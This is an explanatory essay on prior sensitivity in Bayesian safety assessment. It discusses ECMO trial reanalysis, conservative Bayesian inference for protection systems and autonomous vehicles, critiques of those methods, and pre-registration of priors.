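A more practical approach is to use priors that represent people who actually disagree. The statisticians David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar described this approach for clinical trials in 1994. A sceptical prior represents someone who doubts that a new treatment works much better than the old one, and an enthusiastic prior represents someone who expects it to.

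These priors are particularly useful for deciding whether to stop a trial early, because that decision has to convince the people least inclined to accept it. As *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains, researchers who want to stop because the treatment seems to work should check the results against a sceptical prior, and those who want to stop because it seems useless should use an enthusiastic one.

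The same rule would suit a safety case. Under the sceptic's prior, Beta(2, 18), the protection system must pass roughly 4,700 tests without a failure. If it does, the sceptic, the assessor with the uniform prior and the owner will all accept it, without having to agree on whose prior was right.

One of the best-known uses of such priors concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The EOLIA trial tested it on 249 patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Within 60 days, 35% of the patients assigned to early ECMO died, compared with 46% of those who received conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a last resort. The p-value was 0.09, so the investigators reported no significant difference. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than ECMO as a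 rescue measure, while another concluded that it probably had some benefit.

Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the trial under a range of priors. To make the priors understandable, they described each one as an imaginary earlier trial with a stated size and result. They also derived a prior from three real earlier studies.

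| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Any reduction in deaths | At least 2 points | At least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | Essentially none | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, risk of death 33% lower | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, risk 22% lower | 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 93% | 86% | 30% |
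| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 88% | 78% | 13% |
| From earlier studies | Three real studies, at full weight | 99% | 98% | 79% |

The last three columns give posterior probabilities. "Points" are percentage points of mortality, assuming that 46% of patients would die without early ECMO.

Depending on the prior, the probability that early ECMO saves any lives ranges from 88% to 99%, and the probability that it lowers mortality by at least ten points ranges from 13% to 79%. The result is therefore robust for the first claim and fragile for the second. A reader who sees only the first range learns that enthusiasts and sceptics roughly agree there is a benefit, but not that they disagree about whether it is large. A safety case has the same problem if it claims a bound of 1 in 1,000 but reports sensitivity for a bound of 1 in 100.

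Goligher and colleagues also reduced the weight of the three earlier studies, because two of them were not randomised and control patients may have received worse care. Even with a 90% reduction, the probability of some benefit stayed above 90%. Reporting results for several discounts is more informative than reporting one, because readers can look up the result that matches their own trust in the earlier studies.

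A later health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objected that the reanalysis was unplanned, that repeated analyses invite p-hacking and that the priors were "highly flexible". Goligher and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They kept the trial's original hypothesis and outcome, and they used a range of priors because, as they acknowledged, they could no longer ask experts for opinions unaffected by the results.

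They published all the priors, not only the favourable ones, and asked readers to choose the one closest to their own view, which answers much of the complaint about flexible priors. But they still decided where the range ended. They considered the strongly sceptical prior the limit of reasonable doubt because it corresponds to an imaginary trial slightly larger than EOLIA. Both sceptical priors give ECMO an even chance of helping, so no prior in the table represents a reader who expects it to do harm. By a rough calculation, such a reader would be left at even odds after EOLIA only by starting with the equivalent of a 264-patient trial in which ECMO raised the risk of death by about a quarter. That starting point seems hard to defend, and publishing the figure would have strengthened the paper's case.

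### How to make a fragile result look stable

Suppose the owner of the protection system reports the following analysis. The base prior was Beta(1, 2000). To check robustness, the analysts raised b from 2,000 to 4,000 in several steps. The posterior confidence stayed between 95.0% and 99.3% and met the regulator's requirement throughout.

All of this is true but nearly worthless, because the owner varied the prior only in the direction that helps. Every prior in the range gives the claim at least 86% confidence before the first test. The range starts five imaginary tests above 1,995, the point where the backward calculation showed the system would fail. At b = 500, the confidence after testing would have fallen to 78%.

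Pericchi warns that a class of priors with a fixed mathematical form may allow too little variation. This can easily happen by accident. For example, an analyst who has picked Beta(1, b) for convenience will naturally vary b, because it is the only free parameter, and may never think of changing the first parameter from 1.

A reviewer might hope to prevent this by prescribing a standard analysis, such as 10% contamination or power-scaling by 0.5 and 2. But the owner still chooses the base prior, and a more extreme base prior makes the standard analyses look better:

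| Base prior | Confidence with no variation | Power-scaling by 0.5 and 2 | 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 63% | 63% to 63% | 1.5% to 99.7% |
| Beta(1, 2000) | 95% | 86.5% to 99.3% | 89.5% to 95.7% |
| Beta(1, 10000) | almost 100% | 99.8% to 100% | 95.7% to 100% |

An owner who exaggerates by a factor of five passes both checks, because Beta(1, 10000) predicts the clean log so well that a small contamination barely changes the posterior. The uniform prior predicts the log so badly that a contamination of one tenth determines the posterior almost completely, and the result can be nearly anything. Power-scaling misses this sensitivity and makes the uniform prior appear perfectly stable, because a flat density raised to any power is still flat.

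A narrow range around the owner's prior is therefore weak evidence that the prior is good. A reviewer who preferred the analysis with the narrowest range would often choose the most exaggerated prior, as would one who relied on checks for prior-data conflict.

A prior's label can also mislead, so readers should check that a sceptical prior actually makes the test harder. *Efficacy of awake prone positioning in patients with covid-19 related hypoxemic respiratory failure* reviews randomised trials and reports its results under neutral, enthusiastic and sceptical priors. In one analysis, the neutral prior gives an 83% probability that lying face down reduces deaths, while a "minimally skeptical" prior gives 87%. The estimated effect is slightly smaller with the sceptical prior, but its interval is narrower by enough to raise the probability.

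Finally, an owner can adjust the base prior until the software stops giving warnings. Kallioinen and colleagues say twice that nobody should use their method this way. But they changed a prior in one example, a model that predicts body fat from measurements such as wrist size. They had given all the measurements the same prior without noticing that wrists vary much less than waists, and the warning exposed the mistake. They add that the change might have been wrong if the prior had expressed real knowledge.

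### Publishing the tipping point

An owner who publishes the tipping point gives up much of the advantage of choosing the range, because readers can see how little the chosen prior would have to change for the system to fail the requirement. The owner could write: "The system meets the requirement only if the evidence from before the tests is worth at least 1,995 clean tests. We believe it is worth 2,000, for the following reasons."

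The tipping point for a Beta(a, b) prior can't be given as a single value of b, because the b required depends on a. After 1,000 clean tests, b must be about 920 if a is 0.5, 1,995 if a is 1, and 3,740 if a is 2. A graph of this boundary would show a reviewer who wants to add an imaginary failure to the prior how much larger b must be. Prior confidence alone doesn't determine whether a prior passes. These three priors give the claim between about 82% and 89% confidence before testing, but the step-shaped prior described earlier passes from a prior confidence of only 1.1%. The owner should therefore also state how much prior probability lies just above the bound.

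A tipping point also does not show which side of it the truth is on. The regulator can use it to identify what to argue about, but still needs evidence about the supplier, the design and earlier systems to settle the argument.

A second remedy is to have a regulator, or a critic the owner hasn't picked, name the priors before seeing the results, and to require the owner to report the results under all of them. This would prevent the one-sided analysis above, but it gives the choice to people who may have their own reasons to bias it and who usually know less about the system. A critic who doesn't have to give reasons can make a system fail by insisting on Beta(2, 100), which has a mean failure probability of about 1 in 50. The fairest arrangement is probably for both sides to justify their priors in writing.

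The third remedy is to release the data and the code, so that readers can enter their own prior. For a clean log, anyone who knows the number of tests can redo the calculation in a spreadsheet. For a model with many parameters, readers need the program and the test records, which a nuclear operator may have to keep secret for security reasons. Readers can also choose a prior because they like its result, but this does less harm than when the owner does it, because the reader's prior doesn't appear in the safety case as established fact.

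All three remedies concern the prior, so a reader who replaces it still relies on the owner's likelihood. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to sensitivity to the likelihood than to the prior. This is strange, because Pericchi considers errors in the model of the data typically more important than errors in the prior. A good sensitivity analysis should include the case where the 1,000 tests came in similar pairs and were worth only 500 independent ones, because the confidence under Beta(1, 2000) would then be 91.8% and the system would fail.

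### What the guidelines ask for

Published guidelines do ask for sensitivity analysis. John Kruschke's Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines (2021) tell authors to report how the posterior changes under other plausible priors. The WAMBS checklist, which Sarah Depaoli and Rens van de Schoot published in 2017, asks analysts to compare their results with those from a non-informative prior and to check whether the results remain stable when the prior changes. (The name stands for "When to worry and how to avoid the misuse of Bayesian statistics".)

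Empirical studies seldom report the results of sensitivity analyses, according to a 2017 review cited by Kallioinen and colleagues. They suspect that the available methods are too awkward to fit into ordinary work, and they designed their own to need few changes to existing code. Watson and Holmes write that robustness to the prior was a very active research subject from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Interest then fell as faster computation let statisticians build more flexible models, which seemed to make the problem less pressing.

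A sensitivity analysis takes minutes for a safety case with one failure probability and a clean log, so inconvenience can't explain its absence. A regulator who receives such a case without one should ask for it. The guidelines would not have stopped the owner who varied b from 2,000 to 4,000, because that owner did report how the posterior changed under other priors, and it was stable. Comparing the result with one from a non-informative prior is more useful here, because the uniform prior gives 63%, which shows that the result is fragile.

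### Whether a wide range is useless

Many engineers will object that a range of 27% to 95% helps nobody, because the regulator has to say yes or no and the analysis seems to rule nothing out.

Part of the objection is correct. If the class contains every possible prior, the posterior confidence can be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the data. Pericchi describes such results as vacuous. An analyst must therefore leave some priors out, and should give a reason for each exclusion. The analyst could reasonably exclude a prior that puts all its probability on the system failing on half of all demands, since no engineer believes that.

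Looking for the worst prior after seeing the data also raises a more technical worry. If the protection system had failed five times in 1,000 tests, the most damaging place for a tenth of the prior would be a failure probability of exactly 0.005, the observed rate, although nobody proposed that prior beforehand. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning are to some degree opposed in this kind of analysis. Strongly restricting how the priors in the class may predict the data makes the result robust but prevents the analyst from learning from the data. Relaxing those restrictions makes learning possible but makes the result brittle. This is a good reason to choose the class before testing and to keep it modest, but it doesn't justify shrinking the class to a single prior.

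Some statisticians would replace the range with one cautious number. In *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity to the extent that the posterior distribution is unreliable*, Bickel (2017) objects that a set of posteriors leaves open what to report or decide. He proposes taking a root of the posterior odds, with a higher root for a less reliable model. With his suggested default, the square root, odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1, and the 95% for the protection system becomes 81%. If the model is completely unreliable, the answer is always 50%. This gives a regulator a number to compare with a threshold, but someone has to choose the root, and that choice is no easier to justify than the choice of ε. The single number also doesn't show what the disagreement is about.

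The decision depends less on the width of the range than on whether it crosses the threshold. Watson and Holmes similarly think one should judge errors in models generally by how they affect the action. A regulator could accept the system if the range were 96% to 99.9%, or reject it if the range were 27% to 60%, without settling the argument about the prior. If the range is 27% to 95%, the tests haven't settled the matter, and reporting only the 95% would hide that. Regulators who mainly want to avoid accepting an unsafe system can concentrate on the lower end of the range, as conservative Bayesian inference does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relates that method to robust Bayesian analysis.

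A wide range also shows what further evidence is worth collecting. With Beta(1, 2000) and 10% contamination, increasing the number of clean tests from 1,000 to about 1,920 raises the lowest confidence from 89.5% to 95%. The owner of the protection system could run the extra 920 tests in under 16 hours and would then have no need to argue about that tenth of the prior. If the claim were 1 in 10 million, with the prior and the tests scaled up to match, the same improvement would take more than 17 years, and the owner would do better to look for stronger evidence for the prior.

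## Worst-case results from partly stated priors

An engineer who knows the protection system's supplier and design might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that it fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000". She would find it much harder to defend Beta(1, 2000), which also commits her to a probability for every other range of p. Conservative Bayesian inference lets her stop at what she can defend. It has three steps:

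1. The assessor writes down only those statements about p that the evidence supports. Together they form a partial prior.
2. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with these statements.
3. The assessor updates all of these priors with the test results and reports the worst posterior result.

Infinitely many priors are consistent with a single statement, so the third step needs a theorem to identify the worst one. Peter Bishop and four colleagues published the first such theorem in 2011, for the expected failure probability after a series of clean tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for posterior confidence in a claimed bound, the quantity the regulator asks for in the running example.

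### Why the worst prior has two points

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that p is at most ε. (Here ε is a failure probability, not the share of a prior that might be wrong.) The owner claims a bound x, which is higher than ε, and the system passes n tests without a failure. The lowest possible posterior confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ].

We can see why by imagining an opponent who must respect the assessor's statement but otherwise wants the claim to fail. He has to place probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε. All of these values support the claim, so he picks ε, where a clean log is least probable. He can place the remaining 1 − θ anywhere above ε. Between ε and x it would support the claim, so he puts all of it just above x, where, as in the contamination analysis, an unacceptable system is most likely to pass every test.

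The proof by Zhao and colleagues is much the same. They replace any prior with three points, one in each of these ranges, that lead to the same posterior confidence. Then they show that moving the middle point's probability above x lowers the confidence, and shift the other two points to their worst positions.

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and θ at 0.9, the 1,000 clean tests give

lowest confidence = (0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 96%.

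| Prior confidence θ that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Lowest confidence after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 830 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 5,710 |

The classical rule requires 2,995 tests, so a worst-case method can require fewer tests than a method without a prior, if the assessor starts out confident enough.

The assessor's statements represent their beliefs about p, and the two-point prior is only the least favourable prior consistent with those statements. Nobody believes that p is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or slightly above 1 in 1,000, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that such a prior doesn't represent the assessor's beliefs.

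The method also shows how much of an ordinary Bayesian result comes from the shape of the prior curve. Beta(1, 2000), which gave 95% confidence after the 1,000 tests, implies a 63% chance that p is at most 1 in 2,000. An assessor who can defend only that statement gets a worst-case confidence of 74%, and no single statement from the curve gives more than 86.5%. Three statements (63% below 1 in 2,000, 86% below 1 in 1,000 and 98% below 1 in 500) give 91%. The figure approaches 95% as the assessor adds more statements. Salako and Muhammad describe the same convergence for the chance of surviving future demands. An owner who reports 95% under Beta(1, 2000) is therefore relying on many statements, most of which nobody has examined.

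### The choices that remain

The owner no longer chooses a whole distribution but still chooses θ and ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the system passes if θ is at least 0.885. An owner can work backwards from a pass to the required θ as easily as to the 1,995 imaginary tests, and then report that the engineers are "about 90% sure".

θ deserves more of a reviewer's attention than ε, because small errors in θ change the decision. Relaxing ε to 1 in 4,000 raises the required θ only to 0.90. Tightening ε to 1 in 100,000 lowers it only to 0.876, and even a claim that the system never fails would need a θ of 0.875. But if θ is 0.85, the lowest confidence is 93%, which is too low for the system to be accepted. An owner who is sure only that θ lies between 0.85 and 0.95 should use 0.85, because the method assumes the worst case for everything the owner's statements leave open but assumes the statements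 themselves are true.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, reach a similar conclusion about safety claims in general. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where a thorough assessment before operation turned out to be badly wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and is sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 even if that claim is mistaken. The expected failure probability may then be as high as

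0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1 in 100,000,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Proving an even lower failure probability would not reduce the early risk unless it also made the assessor more confident in the proof.

A partly stated prior is easier to review than a full one because a reviewer can read the owner's whole assumption in one sentence and ask what supports it. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults.

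### Conservative is not the same as robust

A result is robust if it changes little across the priors in a sensitivity analysis. Salako and Muhammad explain that a conservative result is the worst value those priors give, and that it is judged by whether that value is acceptable.

A single statement never gives a robust result in the running example. With θ at 0.9, the posterior confidence can be anywhere from 96% to 100%, and with θ at 0.1, from 21% to 100%. The upper limit is always 100% because the assessor's statement allows all the remaining probability to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, where the claim is true. The regulator can still accept the system when θ is 0.9, because even the lowest possible confidence, 96%, is high enough.

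Looking only at the lower end protects against accepting a bad system but ignores the harm of rejecting a good one. If the new protection system is meant to replace a less reliable one, every month of extra testing keeps the less reliable one in service. A regulator in that position should compare the two systems, since a worst case for the new one alone doesn't show which choice is safer.

### Miles without a fatality

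Testing takes far longer for autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used classical statistics to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Zhao and colleagues treated each mile as a test and asked how prior evidence would change this figure. Suppose the developers aimed for a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human one. If the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, 69 million miles are enough, but at 10% confidence the requirement rises to 476 million. It equals RAND's figure when prior confidence is just under 50%. For comparison, cars from the developer Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads when the study came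 out.

The saving of 206 million miles depends entirely on the 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement on human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Such a subsystem needs no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives reasons for doubt, citing studies in which safety monitors were far from perfect and the best object recognition detected only about 80% of objects. Those findings don't rule out a good backup system, but they make 90% confidence look high.

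### What a failure does to the worst case

Earlier versions of the method covered only records without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with failures, since vehicles on public roads do have accidents. The worst-case prior still has two points, but their positions change. A nearly perfect system is very unlikely to fail, so the worst case is now that a system which meets the goal is nearly perfect. The probability θ moves from the point ε to a point near zero, and the observed failure then almost eliminates it.

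To prevent this, the assessor has to state a lowest credible failure probability. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, on the grounds that a tyre or an engine can always fail. They then calculate how many miles would support two bounds, one after a single fatality and the other after 43:

| Method | One fatality, bound of 4.12 per billion miles | 43 fatalities, bound of 8.72 per billion miles |
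|---|---|---|
| Classical | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Worst case with θ = 0.9 | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical row is not quite comparable with the others. One death in 243 million miles, or 43 in 4.97 billion, is a fatality rate about equal to the bound, so neither result supports 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. An ordinary classical upper limit would require almost the same mileage as the uniform prior. The worst-case method requires about three times that mileage after one death and about twelve times after 43.

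Much of this difference comes from the choice of 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor took 10⁻¹² as the lowest credible rate, the 78.9 billion miles would fall to about 45 billion. Each further factor of ten changes the result by 11 billion miles, although no amount of driving would let anyone tell such tiny rates apart. An assessor who reports θ and ε but not the lowest credible rate hides a choice that strongly affects the result.

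The protection system shows the same sensitivity. With θ at 0.9, a single failure in the 1,000 tests cuts the lowest confidence from 96% to 19% if the lowest credible failure probability is 1 in 100,000, to about 2% if it is 1 in a million, and to zero if there is no lower limit. Salako and Muhammad find the same for the chance of surviving future demands. If the assessor has made only one statement, one failure reduces the worst case to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. They reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the method can only use the beliefs the assessor has stated. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but in practice one statement isn't enough for any system that might fail during testing.

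### Bounds tighter than the prior statement

Zhao and colleagues also found that no amount of driving supports a bound below ε. In the running example, an assessor who is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000 can never gain confidence that it is at most 1 in 20,000, even after a million clean tests. The assessor hasn't specified where below 1 in 10,000 the 90% lies, so the opponent can put all of it between the two figures.

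They regard this as a strength because it stops an owner from claiming more than the prior evidence supports. But after a million clean tests, almost anyone would believe that p is below 1 in 20,000, and a method that doesn't use those tests leaves out real evidence. A weak additional statement solves the problem. If the assessor also gives a 1% chance that p is below 1 in 100,000, the worst-case confidence in 1 in 20,000 reaches 95% after roughly 190,000 clean tests, compared with about 60,000 under the classical rule.

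### No prior is worst for every question

The 2011 theorem concerned the expected failure probability, which is also the probability of failure on the next demand. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates it. The worst prior again has two points, with probability θ at ε, but the position of the other point depends on the number of tests.

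Before testing, the opponent would put the remaining 10% of the probability on a system that always fails, which gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 10. One clean test rules that system out, so he must choose a lower failure probability. After 100 clean tests, his best choice is about 1 in 96, which gives an expected failure probability of 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 clean tests, he chooses about 1 in 880, and the expected value is 1 in 7,200.

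The worst prior for confidence in the bound always has its second point just above 1 in 1,000. Mixing up the two priors produces optimism, as Zhao and colleagues show for vehicles. Suppose the owner of the protection system stops after 100 clean tests, takes the worst prior for the expected failure probability, and uses it to calculate confidence in the bound:

| After 100 clean tests, θ = 0.9 | Correct worst prior | Worst prior borrowed from the other question |
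|---|---|---|
| Confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 96% |
| Expected failure probability | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,500 |

With the borrowed prior, the system would pass after 100 tests instead of 830, and the owner could sincerely describe that prior as a published worst case. The prior gives the wrong result because 100 clean tests are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 96, even though that rate poses a high risk on the next demand. A rate slightly above 1 in 1,000 poses less risk on the next demand but is much harder to rule out.

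Salako and Muhammad summarise this by calling conservatism "relative, not absolute". A prior is conservative only for a given claim, data, beliefs and statistical model. Their example uses three claims: a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed, a 90% chance for the next 500, and an 82% chance for the next 1,000. Under the uniform prior, all three require 4,602 clean demands. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the claims now require 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 clean demands, more than ten times as many. The requirements differ because each claim has its own worst prior.

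A reviewer should therefore ask for the theorem that matches the claim. An owner who replies "We used a conservative prior" also needs to say what the prior is conservative about.

### When a new system replaces an old one

Owners often argue that a new system is at least as good as the one it replaces. Littlewood and colleagues note that French railway law and US medical device approval accept such arguments. They show that the obvious choice of prior for the new system, the old system's distribution, gives results that are too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

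A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the old system had an even chance of failing once in 10,000 demands or once in 100. With that prior, 1,000 clean tests give more than 99.9% confidence in the bound, because the tests would almost certainly have caught a system that fails once in 100 demands. Now suppose the engineers improved the design, reducing the failure probability in the bad case to just above 1 in 1,000. The new system is better in one case and equal in the other, yet 1,000 clean tests give only 71% confidence, because they may now miss the bad case.

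The worst case also depends on how sure the assessor is of the improvement. If the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability before testing could still be about 1 in 100, because the remaining 1% of probability might fall on the new system always failing.

Zhao and colleagues combine such a statement with test records from both systems. They consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and then moves to another or receives a major software update. If the assessor is certain that the change did no harm, the vehicle needs no further driving. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million needed originally because the assessor's confidence in the original goal applies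 to the new city only through the comparison.

The same theorem can be used instead of discounting the earlier version's tests by a factor. Suppose the earlier version of the protection system passed 2,000 tests, the new one passed 1,000, and θ is 0.9 for the earlier version. If the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse, the lowest confidence is 96% and the system passes. If the assessor is only 90% sure, the lowest confidence is 93% and the system fails. The result changes when the assessor is just under 93% sure. Engineers may find it easier to debate the chance that a change made the system worse than whether to count 99.7% of the old tests.

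However, a very long clean record for the old version can lower the confidence in the new one. With 10,000 clean tests of the old version instead of 2,000, the lowest confidence falls from 96% to 94%, and with 100,000 it falls to 0.2%. A run of 100,000 clean tests is very unlikely if the old version fails once in 10,000 demands, so the opponent chooses a prior in which the old version was practically perfect and the change made it worse. Engineers would not accept that a better record for the old version makes the new one more dangerous. To avoid this result, the assessor would have to add statements to the prior, for example about the chance that both versions are much better than 1 in 10,000.

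### Doubts about independent tests

So far, the opponent could choose only the prior. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also let the opponent exploit doubts about the likelihood. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if this equals the failure probability p, and positively correlated if it is higher, so that failures and successes cluster. In the extreme case, a system passes either every test or none, and the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − p however many tests are run.

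Three imaginary assessors had different Beta priors for p but the same small doubt about independence, with 5% probability on positive correlation and 5% on negative. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 rose at first, then fell towards zero. Negative correlation made no visible difference. Positive correlation caused the fall, because as the run of clean tests grows very long, it becomes more likely that the tests could not have revealed a failure.

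A simplified version for the protection system has the same effect. If θ is 0.9 as before, and the opponent can assume that half of the remaining 10% consists of unacceptable systems whose test results are perfectly correlated, the lowest confidence after 1,000 clean tests falls from 96% to 92%. It peaks just below 93% at about 2,200 tests and is down to 87% after 10,000, so the system never passes. If the assessor's doubt about independence were 2% instead of 5%, the system would pass after about 1,300 tests.

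The owner would therefore gain more from checking the tests than from running more of them. Salako and Zhao mention demands that are too easy and a checker that overlooks failures as likely causes of a misleading clean log. Their model assumes that the correlation never changes, and it doesn't cover software updates. The fall towards zero may also be less severe for assessors who think the software might contain no faults, since in Salako and Zhao's preliminary results the worst case then stays much closer to the ordinary Bayesian answer.

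### Popov's criticism

Popov objects to any method that describes a vehicle by a single failure probability, which he calls black-box assessment. Such methods treat a mile on an empty motorway the same as a mile in city traffic in the rain, although the risk differs greatly. His alternative gives each operating condition its own failure probability and its own share of the driving, and updates both.

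In his main example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident. Every driving condition now looks safer, yet the vehicle's expected accident rate rises by about 7% on his figures. The cars had driven 127 of the 500 miles in the most dangerous condition, so the model raised that condition's expected share of future driving from 10% to 23%.

This result depends on treating test miles as a sample of future driving. If the company sought out difficult roads, the mix of test miles is a poor guide to where customers will drive, and the expected rate should have fallen. The reverse case, in which a company tests mostly on easy roads, supports Popov better. The company can collect millions of clean miles that provide little evidence about city traffic, and a black-box method would not detect this.

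Popov also claims that conservative Bayesian inference isn't reliably conservative, but he misapplies the theorem when calculating its worst cases. For a bound of 2 accidents per 1,000 miles, he calculates a worst-case confidence of 54%, compared with 36% from his own model. For a bound of 3 per 1,000, the figures are 93% and 76%. His prior gives a 41% chance that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles, and he places this 41% at 1 per 1,000, although the same prior gives only a 2.8% chance of a rate that low. With 2.8%, the theorem gives worst-case confidences of about 5% and 7% for the two bounds, far below his own model's results.

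A smaller discrepancy remains for a bound of 1 per 1,000 miles, where the worst case is 2.8% and Popov's model gives 2.3%. A clean record can't push the worst case below the assessor's prior confidence, but in Popov's model a change in the mix of roads can push the result below it. He is therefore right that the method considers the worst prior within one model and does not protect against a wrong model.

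He also objects that two accidents in 500 miles reduce the worst-case confidence to about one in a million, which he considers extreme. The lowest credible failure probability again causes this result. His comparison exaggerates the contrast with the ordinary black-box method, because his table gives that method the same 5.4% confidence with two accidents as with none, which can't be right.

Zhao and colleagues had already conceded some of this by describing a constant failure probability as a first approximation. Their calculation for a second city also addresses changes of environment, which Popov says black-box results can't handle. That calculation needs only one extra statement, but it treats each city as uniform. Popov's model needs a distribution for every condition and another for the mix of conditions. He also assumes that the conditions' failure probabilities are independent, which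 he admits may be hard to justify, and he calls his examples contrived.

An assessor who has separate records for each operating condition should use them, and could apply the worst-case method to each condition in turn. Similarly, the 96% for the protection system is valid only if the engineers drew the 1,000 tests from the mix of demands that the reactor will produce, even if θ is well supported.

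## What fixing the prior before the data prevents

The worst-case method takes the assessor's statements as given. An owner who has seen the test log can raise θ from 0.85 to 0.9 as easily as swap one Beta distribution for another, and either change can turn a rejection into an acceptance. The usual remedy is pre-specification, in which the owner records the prior, the statistical model and the decision rule before seeing the data, in a form that others can check.

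Fixing the prior in advance helps most when a test fails. Suppose the owner of the protection system registers Beta(1, 2000) and one of the 1,000 tests fails. The confidence that p is at most 0.001 is then 80%, and the regulator rejects the system. Without the registered prior, the owner could have switched to Beta(1, 3740) and reported 95%. A system with p exactly at 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and a 37% chance of failing exactly one. An owner who was free to switch after one failure would therefore get such a system accepted 74% of the time, compared with 37% for an owner who had to keep the registered prior.

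### What to record and how to prove the date

A useful record for the protection system would contain:

- the prior, the evidence for it, and any evidence the owner decided to leave out
- the likelihood, including what counts as a test and as a failure, and why the tests are independent
- the stopping rule
- the acceptance threshold, here 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001
- the other priors and models for the sensitivity analysis
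- the rules for amendments: who may change the plan, on what grounds, and what then happens to tests already run.

The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior for a complete test log, but it affects how often bad systems pass. If the owner may respond to a single failure by extending testing to about 2,740 tests, where the posterior from a Beta(1, 2000) prior reaches 95% confidence again, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound passes 43% of the time instead of 37%.

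Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a standard from Wicherts and colleagues that an ideal plan describes every step, allows only one reading of each, and rules out any other steps. Real plans fall short. Observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands found that the researchers made some decisions without noticing an alternative, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance.

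The simplest way to prove the date is to deposit the plan with the regulator, who issues a receipt. Depositing it in a public registry proves the date to everyone else. If the plan contains secrets, the owner can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, in which editors review the plan and provisionally accept the paper before the experiment starts. A regulator could similarly agree to a prior before testing.

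Whichever method the owner uses, somebody must also be able to verify when the tests took place. A plan with a certified date of 1 March proves little if the owner could have run the tests in February.

### Why the date matters when Bayes' rule ignores it

The argument for registering a prior has four premises:

1. Bayes' rule contains no dates. Beta(1, 2000) and 1,000 clean tests give 95% whether the owner wrote the prior down before the tests or afterwards.
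2. The 95% is only correct if the prior leaves out the test log. Otherwise the log counts twice.
3. A reader who sees only the prior can't tell whether the log influenced it. The experts who supplied it may not know either.
4. If the prior existed before anyone had test results, the results can't have influenced it.

A dated record therefore removes one reason to doubt the posterior, but registering a prior such as Beta(1, 2000) provides no evidence for it.

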